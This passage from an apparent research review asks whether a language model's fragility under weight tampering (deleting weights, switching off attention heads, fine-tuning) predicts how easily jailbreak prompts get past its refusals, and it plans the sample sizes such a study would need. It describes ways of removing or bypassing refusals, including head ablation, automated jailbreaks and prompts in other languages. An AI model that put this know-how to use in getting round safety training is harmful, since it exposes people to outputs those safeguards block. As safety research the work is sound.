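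The effects of two mild forms of tampering, deleting the 15% of weights with the lowest Wanda scores and briefly fine-tuning on harmless text, correlated with the success of the adversarial prompts. They also correlated, less closely, with the success of a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute. In 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning on biology texts recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks, so it gives a cautious upper estimate of what such attacks can recover. Adding tampering results to a prediction of the worst prompt attack based on four attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83, but adding them didn't improve predictions of the average attack.

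This supports the idea that tests on weights can reveal weaknesses to prompts. However, the 65 models all descend from one chat model, and most are successive copies from the same few training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 separately trained models would. The results also concern suppressed knowledge rather than refusal, and most forms of tampering predicted little about results on a second biology test.

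For refusals, Che and colleagues tested only nine models and scored each attack by how much it increased harmful answers. They found no clear correlation between the effects of tampering and single-prompt attacks, but tampering did correlate with an attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation. However, one of the nine models had been trained to comply with everything, so any attack could increase its harmful answers only slightly, which could create a correlation by itself. The team also tried translated prompts and very long prompts but dropped them because they consistently failed, so the study can't show whether tampering predicts failures in other languages.

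### Spreading refusal over more of the model

If making refusals harder to delete also makes them harder to get past with prompts, the two properties probably share a cause, and an intervention like this can be better evidence than a correlation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* that switching off about 50 of Llama 3's 1,024 attention heads could make it answer harmful requests. They also found that successful jailbreak prompts reduced the contribution of the heads that matter most for refusal, so prompts and deletions may suppress the same heads.

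They then fine-tuned four chat models on refusals while randomly switching off, on average, half of the attention heads at each training step. This makes the model learn refusals that don't depend on any particular head. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. Before it, four automated jailbreak attacks produced harmful responses 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models and between 1% and 21% in the fourth. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, so they hadn't just become more cautious.

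This is the best evidence here for a link, but the models also received extra safety training, which might have helped even with no heads switched off. A control trained on the same examples with all heads active would separate the two effects. The attack searches also need to run again on the retrained models, because prompts tuned to the old weights may fail on any changed copy.

### Reasons for and against a link

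A change of wording can act on a matrix exactly as a change of weights does. Suppose a matrix W receives a list of numbers x, and new wording changes it to x + Δx. The output is

W(x + Δx) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = WΔx xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Rewording a prompt changes the input to a weight matrix, and for that one input the change has the same effect as a rank-one edit to the matrix. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and weights of typical size 0.02, changing the input by a tenth of its length in a typical direction is equivalent to an edit of about 0.16% of the matrix's Frobenius norm. A model that tolerated every edit of that size to the matrix would also tolerate every such change to its input.

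Testing random changes to the weights doesn't establish whether a model will fail in use, because such tests almost never sample the particular directions that a prompt can produce. Adding noise to the activations is closer to what a prompt does. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that small shifts in activations can trigger unsafe responses in aligned models. They attribute this to training that changes surface behaviour more than internal representations.

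A looser argument is that networks in flat regions of the loss often do better on new data, a finding *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) reports from earlier work. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* aims to reduce unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar conditions by making training less sensitive to weight changes. But in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the image classifiers with the largest basins did worst on new images.

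The main argument against a link is that many failures in use happen because the model doesn't recognise harm. If a model's refusals relied on half its weights but its safety training was entirely in English, those refusals would be very hard to remove by editing the weights, yet the model might answer the same requests in Zulu. Another model might recognise harm in every language but depend on a single direction to turn that recognition into a refusal. Its refusals would be reliable in use but easy to delete. Rescaling the weights can also change a basin's width without changing the model's behaviour.

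### How many models a study would need

A standard formula gives the number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% threshold:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

Measurement noise raises this number because it shrinks the observed correlation. If R₁ is the share of variation in fragility scores that is real rather than noise, and R₂ is the same share for failure rates, the observed correlation is the true correlation times √(R₁R₂). Vicuna's two published VISAGE scores differ by 4.1 points, while scores across the four main models have a standard deviation of 5.5, which suggests an R₁ of very roughly 0.7. The last column assumes R₁ = 0.7 and R₂ = 0.8.

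| True correlation | Models needed, no noise | Models needed, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 27 |

If the study tested four kinds of failure (other languages, long conversations, agent tasks and 4-bit copies) and used a stricter threshold to match, the middle figure would rise from 54 to about 75. The study should also control for each model's ordinary refusal rate and general ability, which would require only a couple more models. Without those controls, a fragility measure could appear to predict failures only because weakly trained models do badly on every test.

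Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In Chang and colleagues' data, two chat models from the same pretraining run share about 81% of the variation in overall failure rate, and two from different runs on the same data share 49%. If fragility clusters in the same way, their 150 models provide about as much evidence as 57 independent ones, which is just enough to detect a true correlation of 0.5 between fragility and one kind of failure.

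Researchers could start with those models, because Chang and colleagues released the weights and the verdicts on each prompt. They would only need to add the fragility measurements, using the same deletions and random directions for every model. All 150 models had the same safety training, so this would test only whether differences in fragility that arise in pretraining predict failures. A second set of models would have to vary the safety training. In both sets, researchers could leave out one family of related models at a time, predict its failure rates from the others, and check whether adding the fragility measure makes the predictions more accurate than using plain refusal tests alone.
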